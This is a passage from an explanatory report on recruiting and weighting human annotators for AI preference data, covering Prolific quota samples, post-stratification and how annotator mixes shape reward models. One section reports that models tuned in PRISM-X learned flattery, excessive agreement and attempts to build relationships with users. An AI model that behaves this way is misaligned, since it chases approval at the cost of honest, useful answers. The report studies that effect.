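Community Alignment contains far more choices per person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, 2026) used data from 200 of its English-language annotators, who had a median of 225 usable pairs each, to train a reward model with a shared part and a personal adjustment for each annotator. Removing the personal adjustments changed the model's accuracy on new pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found no reliable benefit from personal adjustments on PRISM either.

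To check that the method could detect personal tastes, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found strong, consistent tastes of that kind, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that matter only on certain subjects, such as a preference for religious comfort after a death.

These results are evidence against large differences between groups across all prompts, but not against small average shifts like those in ratings of offence.

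### Which prompts divide groups

Group differences seem largest when a prompt touches on identity, morality or politics. The same pattern appears in general surveys. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Americans' political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. These are opinions about society rather than chatbots, but they make it plausible that conservatives and liberals would disagree more about a model's answer on motherhood than about its answer on savings accounts.

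Most HUMAINE conversations were requests for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking, which gave Democrats and Republicans few reasons to disagree. This may explain why politics affected the rankings so little. The effect may be larger in a dataset about immigration or abortion.

The five-country survey suggests that national differences in values nearly disappear for everyday requests. There is less evidence about other traits, because the published comparison is between countries, not age or political groups. A researcher collecting labels on travel plans and emails has little reason to expect large group differences, but can't yet rule them out for age.

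The responses matter as much as the prompt, since annotators can only disagree about differences they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but the labels can't show this difference in preference if both responses are secular.

When the researchers used ordinary sampling to get four responses to an everyday prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. PRISM used ordinary sampling from its 21 models, and HUMAINE took one ordinary response from each of two models. Both may therefore understate how much groups disagree about values, though letting participants choose their own topics makes some other differences between groups look like matters of taste.

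## Whom the annotators represent: purposes, quotas and weights

If older and younger annotators sometimes prefer different responses, a researcher has to decide how many of each to hire. The usual advice is to make the sample representative, which requires choosing whom it should represent: a country's adults, a chatbot's customers, the people a bad response might hurt, or the company that pays for the labels. Each choice calls for different annotators.

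### What the annotators are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement by answering as the designers would if they had time to read every pair. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or likes. Or they may have authority, meaning the developer has a reason to follow their choice because of who they are, whether or not they are right.

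The roles matter most when designers and annotators disagree. Suppose the designers think response A is better and 70% of annotators choose B. If the annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, they have made a mistake and the designers can overrule them. If the annotators are providing evidence, the designers should reconsider, although they may have better evidence of their own. If the annotators have authority, the designers should train the model towards B even if they still prefer A.

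Coyne explains whom to recruit for each role. The last two columns of the table apply that reasoning to the filters available on Prolific.

| Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit | Screening that fits | Screening that works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | A test of agreement with the designers | Quotas that bring in people with other tastes |
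| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Knowledge tests, checked credentials | Identity filters used as a proxy for knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A cross-section of the community, or people who know it well | Membership of the community, quotas | Degree filters, tests of agreement |
| Authority | A random or representative group of the public | Quotas, or ideally a lottery | Nearly every filter that excludes part of the public |

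Whether to screen by approval rate is harder to decide, because every role requires people who read the responses. For the first two roles, a 99% threshold does little harm beyond excluding some good annotators. For the other two, it also excludes part of the public for reasons unrelated to their views. An attention check in the study itself is easier to justify, since it tests whether someone did this task properly.

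Coyne distinguishes diverse groups, which cover a wide range of relevant differences, from representative ones, whose make-up roughly matches the population's. A researcher who wants to know what most people consider offensive needs a representative group. When the aim is to find out how a response could harm people, including those who would notice the harm matters more than matching the population's proportions, even if they make up 1% of the public.

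One project can need several groups of people, so Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for each quality. The designers may decide by their own taste whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, but a question about offensive song lyrics needs answers from a cross-section of the community. Most projects ask one group which response is better and use its answers for every quality.

Researchers can also recruit a representative group and then lose the benefit by removing dissenters or keeping only the winning response from each vote. Coyne warns that a company could then appear to share responsibility for its model with the public while keeping nearly all the control.

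### Objections to the three roles

The authority role is the easiest to question. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority if they are a random or representative group and the designers agree to be bound by them, much as governments set up independent agencies. Some philosophers also defend choosing legislators by lot. But a fair lottery gives everyone a chance of selection, and people who have never joined Prolific have none. Annotators also lack the legal protection that an independent agency usually has from the government that created it. The developer chooses the prompts, writes the question and can discard the labels. Annotators who think they are picking the more helpful response have not agreed to decide policy either. Coyne suggests making the role clearer, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce an output, but this solves only the problem of annotators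 not knowing what they are deciding.

Coyne's example of a question for public authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the election has a factual winner, but argues that refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Someone who thinks users have a right to accurate answers could reply that a majority cannot give up that right for them.

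For factual questions, such as whether a medication dose is correct, Coyne recommends relying on annotators' evidence because designers know no more than annotators do, but both may know too little. If five annotators each have a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, this falls to 32%. Annotators' failure to spot errors in assertive responses shows that the 40% case is realistic, and a quota sample of the public would not help.

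Coyne also considers demands for representation misplaced when annotators only extend the designers' judgement. That is true if the designers want a model that suits themselves. But most companies want one that suits their customers, and Coyne allows that designers' preferences can depend on what other people prefer. Such a company needs evidence about its customers, and its designers' personal taste is a poor substitute.

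### Who is on Prolific

A researcher who wants a sample that represents the public can recruit only from Prolific's pool. When Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023, they counted 111,572 Prolific members who were fluent in English. About two-thirds were in the US (38,114) or the UK (37,408). South Africa had 7,061 and was the only African country with any. Asia outside Israel had 196. The pool has changed since then, but Prolific still doesn't accept residents of Turkey, Lithuania, Colombia or Costa Rica, although all four countries belong to the OECD.

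The researchers also required people to live in the country where they were born, so that expatriates wouldn't stand in for locals. This reduced the pool of available people by only 10% overall, but by half in Switzerland and from 196 people to 32 in Asia. It also excluded immigrants, who are part of the public in the countries where they live. Even so, 12% of the final PRISM sample reported living outside their country of birth, partly because some Prolific profiles were out of date or wrong.

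Prolific says that people in the supported countries mostly hear about it by word of mouth or on social media. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, cite evidence that online annotators tend to be younger and better educated than the public, earn less, and spend more time at home and alone. Some of these differences could affect preference labels directly. For example, someone who spends most of the day alone may value a chatty response more than someone who reads it between meetings.

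In July 2021, a teenager's TikTok video recommending Prolific as a way to earn money drew more than four million views. About 30,000 people signed up, mostly women in their twenties, according to Prolific. Co-founder Phelim Bradley said women's share of responses rose from about 50% to as high as 75%, Futurism reports. According to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021), the surge disrupted around a third of the studies active at the time, and one researcher's sample was 91% female. Bradley thought most of the studies could be salvaged.

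The damage was widespread because Prolific had not balanced samples by default, and many researchers had assumed that an unfiltered sample would contain roughly equal numbers of men and women. Prolific credited the platform fee for studies in which fewer than a quarter of participants were men, unless the researcher had filtered by sex or gender.

The change in the sex ratio alone would usually have had little effect on preference labels. If 60% of women and 50% of men prefer response A, raising women's share from 50% to 75% moves A's total from 55% to 57.5%. The change in age may have mattered more. A researcher who responded by recruiting equal numbers of men and women could still have ended up with young women and older men, and mistaken an age difference for a sex difference.

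Prolific's waitlist now helps to balance the participant pool, according to its *Participant FAQs*. A viral video should therefore lengthen the waitlist rather than change who takes part in studies the following week.

### How a quota sample fills up

A quota sample has a set number of places for each group. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Quota sampling guidance* (2018) classes it as non-probability sampling, because nobody knows each person's chance of selection. Researchers know that chance when they draw a random sample of the public, and can use it to calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. A quota sample can have exactly the right proportion of each group and still be filled with people who are unusual for their group.

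Prolific offers quota samples, which it calls representative samples, only for the UK and the US. The standard version combines five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups into 50 subgroups, such as Asian women aged 25 to 34. Other versions replace ethnicity with politics or region. Researchers must recruit at least 300 people but pay no extra fee.

Prolific first gives each subgroup one place, then divides the remaining places according to census shares. If the company follows this rule exactly, a subgroup with 20% of the population will get 51 places out of 300 instead of 60, because the first 50 places are divided equally among the subgroups. In a sample of 3,000, it will get 591 instead of 600, so the distortion almost disappears. Annotators then fill the places largely first come, first served.

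After 48 hours, most samples are at least 90% full, and the researcher can open any unfilled places to people of other ages. Prolific then tries to preserve the balance of sex and ethnicity, but the age balance can change. In most cases it expects a final "accuracy" of 95% or more, which is the share of all the age, sex and ethnicity requirements that the people in the sample meet.

A sample can have a high accuracy figure and still include far too few people from one group. Suppose a sample of 1,000 reserves 380 places for people aged 55 or over, but younger people fill the last 100. Those 100 people still meet their other two requirements, so the sample meets 2,900 of its 3,000 requirements for age, sex and ethnicity, and accuracy is 96.7%. But only 28% of the sample is aged 55 or over, instead of 38%. Researchers should compare the finished sample with the population group by group.

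The categories can also hide gaps. Everyone aged 55 or over is in one band, so a sample can meet its quota with people in their late fifties and hardly anyone over 75. The five ethnic groups follow a British scheme of White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other, with no Hispanic category. *AI, Morality, and Sentience*, a US survey of attitudes to AI, used Prolific's representative option in late 2024. According to *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, 8% of that sample was Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population. The sample was closer to the census on age, with 36.5% aged 55 or over compared with 38%.

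Kirk and colleagues also found gaps when they compared their two representative samples with the census. The usable part of the American sample contained 297 people but no Asian women aged 45 to 54. They then selected people to match census shares, but this reduced the sample to 230 and White people were still overrepresented. They point out that discarding people to match the population on known traits leaves fewer to represent it on unknown ones, such as income or temperament.

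### Errors that quotas leave in place

Eckman and colleagues use two terms from survey research to describe how a group of annotators can be unrepresentative. Coverage error comes from people missing from the pool, and sampling error comes from which pool members do the annotation. Quotas for age and sex cannot fix coverage error, and they fix only part of sampling error.

Annotators on Prolific also choose their studies, after seeing each one's name, description, reward and expected length. A title such as "Compare two AI chatbots" will probably attract people who like chatbots and put off those who distrust them. Suppose half the pool uses chatbots every week, and these weekly users are twice as likely as others to take part. They will make up two-thirds of the sample. If 70% of them prefer response A but only 50% of the others do, A will get 63.3% of the labels instead of 60%. Age quotas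 won't correct this if weekly users in every age group are more likely to take part.

A vaguer title would reduce the problem, but annotators need to know enough to give informed consent. Researchers can instead ask annotators how often they use chatbots and compare the answers with a good survey of the public. Recruiting only weekly chatbot users is sensible if the developer wants to represent current customers.

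Extra filters can bias a quota sample even when every quota is full. Suppose a quarter of people over 55 have degrees, and 70% of those graduates prefer response A, compared with 40% of non-graduates, so 47.5% of the whole age group prefer A. A researcher who fills the over-55 quota with only graduates will get 70%, even though the sample has the correct number of older people.

Prolific doesn't let researchers filter its representative samples by typical criteria such as a degree, 200 past submissions and 99% approval. Researchers can exclude only specific people or those who took part in their earlier studies. They could screen people out within the study, but Prolific strongly advises against this because the results then represent only those who pass. They could also build quotas by hand from several filtered studies, but those results would likewise represent only people who pass the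 filters.

### Weighting the labels

Researchers who already have an unbalanced sample can use post-stratification, which weights each group's answers to match its share of the population. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge the same pair of responses, but they are much younger as a group than the population they are supposed to represent.

| Age group | Annotators | Share of population | Weight per annotator | Prefer response A |
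|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 600 | 28% | 0.47 | 70% |
| Middle | 300 | 34% | 1.13 | 55% |
| Oldest | 100 | 38% | 3.80 | 40% |

Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. For the oldest group, that is 38% divided by 10%, or 3.8.

Raw result = 0.60 × 70% + 0.30 × 55% + 0.10 × 40% = 62.5%

Weighted result = 0.28 × 70% + 0.34 × 55% + 0.38 × 40% = 53.5%

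Weighting turns a clear preference for A into a narrow one. The gap in Bradley–Terry scores that fits the labels falls from 0.51 to 0.14.

The correction makes the result less precise, because more than a third of it now depends on 100 people. Survey researchers express this loss as an effective sample size, the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

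The effective sample size here is about 510, so weighting increases the margin of error from about 3.0 percentage points to 4.3. Weighting is still worthwhile because the raw result was nine points off. If support for A had been 61%, 60% and 59% in the three groups, the raw result would have been only 0.6 points off, and weighting would have added more error than it removed.

Weights also let a researcher recruit extra people from a small group without giving them too much influence on the overall result. If a group makes up 13% of the population, a proportional sample of 1,000 includes 130 of its members and measures their preferences to within about 8.6 percentage points. Recruiting 500 members and 500 other people reduces that margin to 4.4 points. Weighting then restores the population's proportions in the overall result, but reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 646.

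According to Eckman and colleagues, machine-learning researchers typically don't correct unrepresentative samples. One reason is that they often have only about three labels for each item. If a tenth of annotators are in the oldest group, 73% of items will have no label from that group to weight. A researcher can still weight labels across the whole dataset by multiplying each label's penalty by the annotator's weight when training the reward model. HUMAINE instead weighted its estimates for each group.

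*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes duplicating labels from underrepresented groups. If an item has six labels from one group and three from another, but the population is evenly split, the researcher duplicates the three. The paper recommends choosing traits that influence both who takes part and how they label, then finding reliable population figures for those traits. Weighting by a trait that affects only one of the two doesn't help. Census figures cover the age and sex of the general population but not of a particular chatbot's users, so a developer may first need to survey its own customers.

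### What weights cannot repair

Weighting can't represent a group with no members in the sample. If nobody over 75 took part, giving more weight to people aged 60 in their place assumes that both groups have the same preferences. The same applies to countries where Prolific doesn't recruit.

Weights can also magnify the difference between people on Prolific and others of the same age. Suppose that 40% of the oldest annotators prefer A, as in the table, but only 30% of all people that age do. Then 49.7% of the population prefers A, so the weighted result of 53.5% is 3.8 points too high and wrongly puts A ahead. The same error adds only one point to the raw result, because the group makes up a tenth of the sample. The weighted result is still much closer to the truth than the raw one, but it depends heavily on whether 100 older Prolific users are typical of their generation.

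With these weights, an answer from one of the oldest annotators counts about eight times as much as an answer from one of the youngest, even if the older annotator clicked at random or asked a chatbot to choose. A researcher should therefore check the people with the largest weights most carefully.

The AI attitudes survey suggests that these hidden differences can be large. The researchers put the same questions to 1,510 Americans in Prolific's representative sample and 1,099 recruited through Ipsos and other survey panels. In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% in the other group. The Prolific group was better educated, more liberal and less religious. After the researchers weighted the answers to match the census, the groups still differed significantly on 82% of questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific group supported a ban on developing sentient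 AI, compared with 66% of the other group.

The researchers then estimated that traits such as age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI explained 4.3% of the gap in moral concern about AI. On four of the six measures, adjusting for these traits would have widened the gap. They conclude that it would be hard to make the Prolific results match the others by adjusting for demographics.

This is good evidence that two samples can match on the main demographics and still disagree. It is weaker evidence that the Prolific sample was the inaccurate one, because the comparison group was also a quota sample from online panels, with its own selection problems. With about 2,600 people, even fairly small gaps are statistically significant. The questions were about attitudes to AI, and the differences might be smaller if people were choosing between two recipes.

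### Letting one group choose for another

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. Each simulated group chose, from 21 existing models, the one its members had rated highest on average. Ideally, the researchers would have trained a separate model on each group's labels, but that was beyond the scope of the project.

They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative American sample, as well as groups of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over. They then measured how well the chosen model suited the whole sample, people who weren't men, people who weren't White, and people under 45. Their two measures of this "welfare" were the model's average rating and how often people chose it in the opening round of a conversation, when it appeared alongside up to three others.

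Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population less well. Groups of 100 men also chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100. The researchers compared the full range of outcomes as well as the averages, and found that the representative groups' choice was at least as likely as the men's to reach any given minimum rating.

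Groups of 100 White people seemed to do better for the whole sample than representative groups did, but worse for people who weren't White. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose three-quarters of the population is White, and White people and everyone else rate two models as follows.

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 70 | 66 |
| Everyone else | 55 | 63 |
| Whole population | 66.25 | 65.25 |

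Model M is better than model N by one point on average. White people prefer M by four points, so a group of 100 of them will choose it quite reliably. A representative group prefers it by only one point and will more often choose N by chance. The all-White group therefore produces a slightly higher average, but everyone else gets a model they rate eight points lower. A developer who looks only at the average would conclude that the less representative group chose better.

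The results were similar in the UK sample and when the researchers filled in missing ratings. But they drew the groups from the same few hundred people whose welfare they measured, so a group's preferences could partly reflect its members' individual quirks. As with PRISM's rankings, differences in topic could also explain some of the results. In the simulation, groups only choose among finished models, while training on a mixed group's labels could produce a model that none of its members would have picked from that list.

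No model won the support of a majority. The most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it with three others, compared with 25% by chance. Inconsistency explains some of this shortfall, since people in PRISM-X named the same favourite twice only 68.8% of the time. But if everyone had shared one favourite and been that inconsistent, it would have won about 82% of the time. The rest could come from differences between people or between their questions. If people want different things, a perfectly representative group of annotators can find the model that suits the public best on average, but many users would still be better off with another one.

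## How the mix of annotators changes a trained model

Developers usually use annotators' labels to train a model rather than to choose among finished ones. They nearly always pool the labels as if one person had given them all. When annotators disagree, the model learns a compromise that depends on how many annotators of each kind the researcher recruited.

### One score for two groups

Suppose one group of annotators prefers response X to response Y 90% of the time, and another group prefers X only 20% of the time. A reward model trained on the first group's labels would score X higher by 2.20, while one trained on the second group's would score Y higher by 1.39. If the first group supplies 70% of the pooled labels, the share favouring X is

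0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 20% = 69%

When 69% of the labels favor X over Y, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(0.69/0.31), or +0.80. If the first group supplies only 40% of the labels, X's share falls to 48% and the gap to −0.08. The reward model then scores Y higher, although no annotator has changed their mind. This reversal happens when the first group supplies less than about 43% of the labels.

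Training can turn a modest gap between the scores of X and Y into a large difference in how often the language model writes them. Developers typically reward the model for high scores but penalise it for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of X over Y by exp(k × gap), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. The table assumes that the model wrote X and Y equally often before training.

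| First group's share of labels | Labels favouring X | Score gap | Responses that are X if k = 1 | Responses that are X if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | +0.80 | 69% | 98% |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | 48% | 40% |

With the weaker penalty, the response preferred in 69% of the labels makes up 98% of the model's responses. The second group would hardly ever see Y, even though it prefers Y four times out of five.

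In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derived a minimum error for a single reward model on each group of annotators. This minimum rises as the group's share of the annotators falls and as its preferences become more unusual. They then used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and trained reward models on the labels while varying the size of each group.

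| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the drop in accuracy on the minority's choices had occurred at 2:1, where the reward model already predicted them no better than chance. A developer could easily miss this because overall accuracy on test data with the same 10:1 mix as the training data would be 69%, about the same as with equal groups. Real groups probably overlap more than simulated ones that follow fixed instructions, so real losses should be smaller.

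*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that there may be no single set of scores that fits a mixed group, even if the Bradley–Terry formula describes each member perfectly. Suppose the two groups are now equal in size, and each prefers Y to a third response, Z, at the same rate as it prefers X to Y. Then 55% of labels favour X over Y and 55% favour Y over Z. Each result implies a score gap of 0.20, so X should score 0.40 higher than Z and win 60% of their comparisons. It would win only 52%, because the first group would choose X almost every time and the second almost never. The reward model's best-fitting scores therefore get all three comparisons slightly wrong.

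### What a Borda count loses

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies the compromise that the scores reach. It covers labels with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. The paper proves that a reward model trained on these pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any response any score, and an equal chance of comparing every pair.

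Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The table adds made-up scores for how useful three responses are to high-income and low-income users.

| Response | Usefulness to the richer 80% | Usefulness to the poorer 20% | Average usefulness | Borda count |
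|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 90% |
| Campus life | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grants | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 20% |

The response about grants is the most useful on average but has the lowest Borda count. A comparison records that a poorer student chose this response, but not that it could determine whether the student can afford college. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from anonymous comparisons. Ratings would show how strongly people feel, but people use rating scales differently.

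Ignoring how strongly people feel is sometimes an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that a Borda count generally gives the same ranking as average usefulness when people's reactions vary in the same way for every response. The two rankings differ when one response matters far more to some people than to others.

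A Borda count also makes the winner depend on which other responses the developer includes. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, but Y has the higher Borda count, 70% to 60%, because everyone prefers it to Z. The best-fitting scores put Y above X by about 0.3. Without Z, they would put X above Y by 0.41.

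Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If X's supporters falsely ranked Y last, Y's count would fall to 40% and X would win. Paid annotators on Prolific have little reason to do this, since most will never use the finished model, but customers or activists who give feedback on a chatbot they use might try it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average usefulness training can lose in the worst case. In their analysis, usefulness runs from 0 to 1. If annotators pick a perfect response over a useless one 99.3% of the time, and each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. Standard training can do much worse, especially when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

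Nash learning has the best guarantee. It looks for a model whose responses win at least half their comparisons against those of any permitted rival. It would choose X in the three-way example, but it would also choose essay tips over information about grants, because 80% of students prefer the tips. These examples are worst cases built to show what could go wrong, and they don't measure how much is lost with an ordinary dataset.

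### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train a reward model for each group. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues did this for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They tuned a separate copy of a general reward model on each country's labels from PRISM, a dataset in which annotators rated responses in their own conversations. Averaged across the countries, the general model predicted 58.6% of annotators' choices and the tuned copies predicted 62.1%.

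The refined method reached 63.4% accuracy. It concentrated on labels that contradicted the general model, but gave less weight to the strongest contradictions. Reducing their weight makes sense if they are mostly mistakes, but it also mutes a country's most distinctive preferences. Training only on the contradictory labels, without reducing their weight, lowered accuracy to 46.9%.

The gain from national models is small, and some of it could come from learning what PRISM conversations are like rather than from learning national preferences. The main comparison cannot separate the two because it does not include a model tuned on an equal number of PRISM labels from other countries. In South Africa, ordinary tuning on local labels reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 61.8%. Using separate models also leaves fewer labels for each group and requires the developer to know which group a user belongs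 to.

Knowing an annotator's demographic group may not help much in predicting their ratings. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one reward model on pooled PRISM labels and then adjusted its scores to each annotator's use of the rating scale. This reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency could explain the adjustments. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the differences in how high people tended to rate. The adjustments don't change which response the model expects someone to prefer, so its accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%.

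A developer who doesn't know which groups matter can try to find them in the labels. Chakraborty and colleagues trained two reward models, assigned each simulated annotator to the one that better explained their choices, and retrained both. After four rounds of this, every annotator was in the right group. Real annotators are less consistent, and some give very few labels. Gölz and colleagues point out that sorting people into groups is hopeless if each person makes only one comparison. A strict limit on labels per person, like PrivacyAlign's, therefore leaves little evidence about what each person wants.

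Another remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each response an average score and a spread. Suppose A's average is one point above B's. If both responses have a spread of 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will choose A. If A's spread is 2 and B's is still 0.5, the prediction falls to 69%. A controversial response wins some comparisons with excellent responses and loses some to poor ones, unlike a response that everybody finds mediocre.

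The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some labels identify the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts, and the new models did so for 31% to 32%. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution of scores, the best new model preferred the harmful answer for 13% of the prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

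This is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict between two sets of instructions, but differences between demographic groups are usually less sharp. A wide spread doesn't show who disagrees or why, and careless clicking can also produce one. A developer who always chooses the cautious option may end up with responses that few people either dislike or want.

A developer can also protect the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues' method repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the current responses the lowest score, then trains the language model to raise that score. In a small test, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while the new method produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because the two preferences were compatible.

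Another experiment used larger models and three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 comparing the results with the original model's responses. For the group that would have been the minority, the new method won 56% to 60% of comparisons, while ordinary training on a 10:1 mix won 45% to 46%. But the new method seems to have had equal numbers from each group. Ordinary training on equal groups won 52% to 54%, so much of the improvement could have come from recruiting a better mix. Each test used only 50 prompts.

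Protecting the worst-off group can give everyone else worse responses. Suppose 90% of users rate one response 80 and the rest rate it 40, while everyone rates another response 45. A rule that protects the worst-off group picks the second response, which lowers the average rating from 76 to 45. Preference labels also can't show which group is worst off, because they determine only the gaps between a group's scores for different responses. Adding five points to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices but could change which group the rule protects, so the developer has to decide how to compare the groups.

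### PRISM-X: pooled and personal tuning

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the PRISM labels. One copy learned from pooled labels. The other also learned a short code for each annotator, so that it could follow that person's preferences. The 530 annotators who returned from the original study then talked to both copies without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original Llama and to a version that was given a description of each annotator in its instructions.

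| Model | Favourite after the first response | Rating compared with the original, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

People preferred both tuned models to the original, and about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from tuning without any personal information. Personal tuning added only 1.5 points. When people ranked the models after full conversations, the difference between the two tuned models was not statistically significant. Responses based on descriptions of users did worst, partly because they were shorter.

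The models learned some undesirable behavior. First responses grew from about 306 characters to 355, even though the PRISM researchers had instructed the original 21 models to stay under 50 words so that length would matter less. On scales from 1 to 10, the tuned models scored 0.50 higher for flattery and excessive agreement and 0.63 higher for trying to build a relationship with the user. They also scored 0.46 higher for giving specific answers, the trait most closely linked to higher ratings. Once Kirk and colleagues accounted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, but the personal model kept a clear one.

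A more varied group of annotators wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to flatter. Pooling their judgments partly cancels out opposing tastes but strengthens any that the groups share, which may include a liking for flattery.

PRISM-X shows that pooling labels from many countries can produce a model that people like, but it does not show that the variety of annotators was the reason. Testing that would require comparing the model with another copy tuned on the same number of labels from a narrower group, such as White Americans. The pooled model may also have learned some group differences indirectly. For example, if people in one country ask more about religion, the model can learn how they like those questions answered without data on where they live.

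### Training on one group's labels

Ali and colleagues compared groups of Prolific annotators more directly by training separate models on each group's ratings of responses about gender. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They repeated the experiment with seven language models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

| Annotators compared | What changed in the model | Average difference |
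|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black annotators | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher with White annotators' ratings |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of annotators affected how the models behaved. The effects were fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. The effects were also narrow. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings didn't noticeably change emotional awareness.

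Conservatives and Black annotators rated the responses as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. One explanation is that stricter annotators teach a model a higher standard. Another is that the scores, which came from GPT-4o-mini, are closer to the judgements of liberals and White annotators. The researchers found 85% agreement between these scores and human experts' judgements, but the experts could share the same bias. Asking people from each group which model they preferred would be a better test.

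The same study also tested what happens when researchers remove disagreement before training.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each response | 22.9 |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The comparison between averages and majority votes supports this conclusion, because both methods reduce several ratings to one. The result for full agreement is weaker evidence, because annotators disagreed on about 85% of responses, which probably left that model fewer than 300 examples to learn from. Even so, the results support the concern that dropping split votes, as the pirate project did, discards useful information. A model can also become less toxic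 without reflecting any group's views more accurately.

### Whether the rest of training dilutes the effect

Preference labels are only one influence on a finished model. The choice of annotators may matter little compared with the model's pretraining text, the other stages of training and the growing number of labels that come from AI.

The starting model has a lasting influence. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. In an earlier pair of reward models, also trained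 on the same data, the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest.

Closing most of this gap took roughly 100,000 pairs of responses, and the same amount of data didn't close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen. The pirate project had 1,000 pairs before filtering, and Raj's reward model used about 27,000 from PRISM. In projects of this size, the choice of starting model could matter more than a moderate change in the mix of annotators. But Christian and colleagues tested only one-word answers, and two groups' labels can still change the same starting model in different ways. Ali and colleagues found consistent differences across seven starting models.

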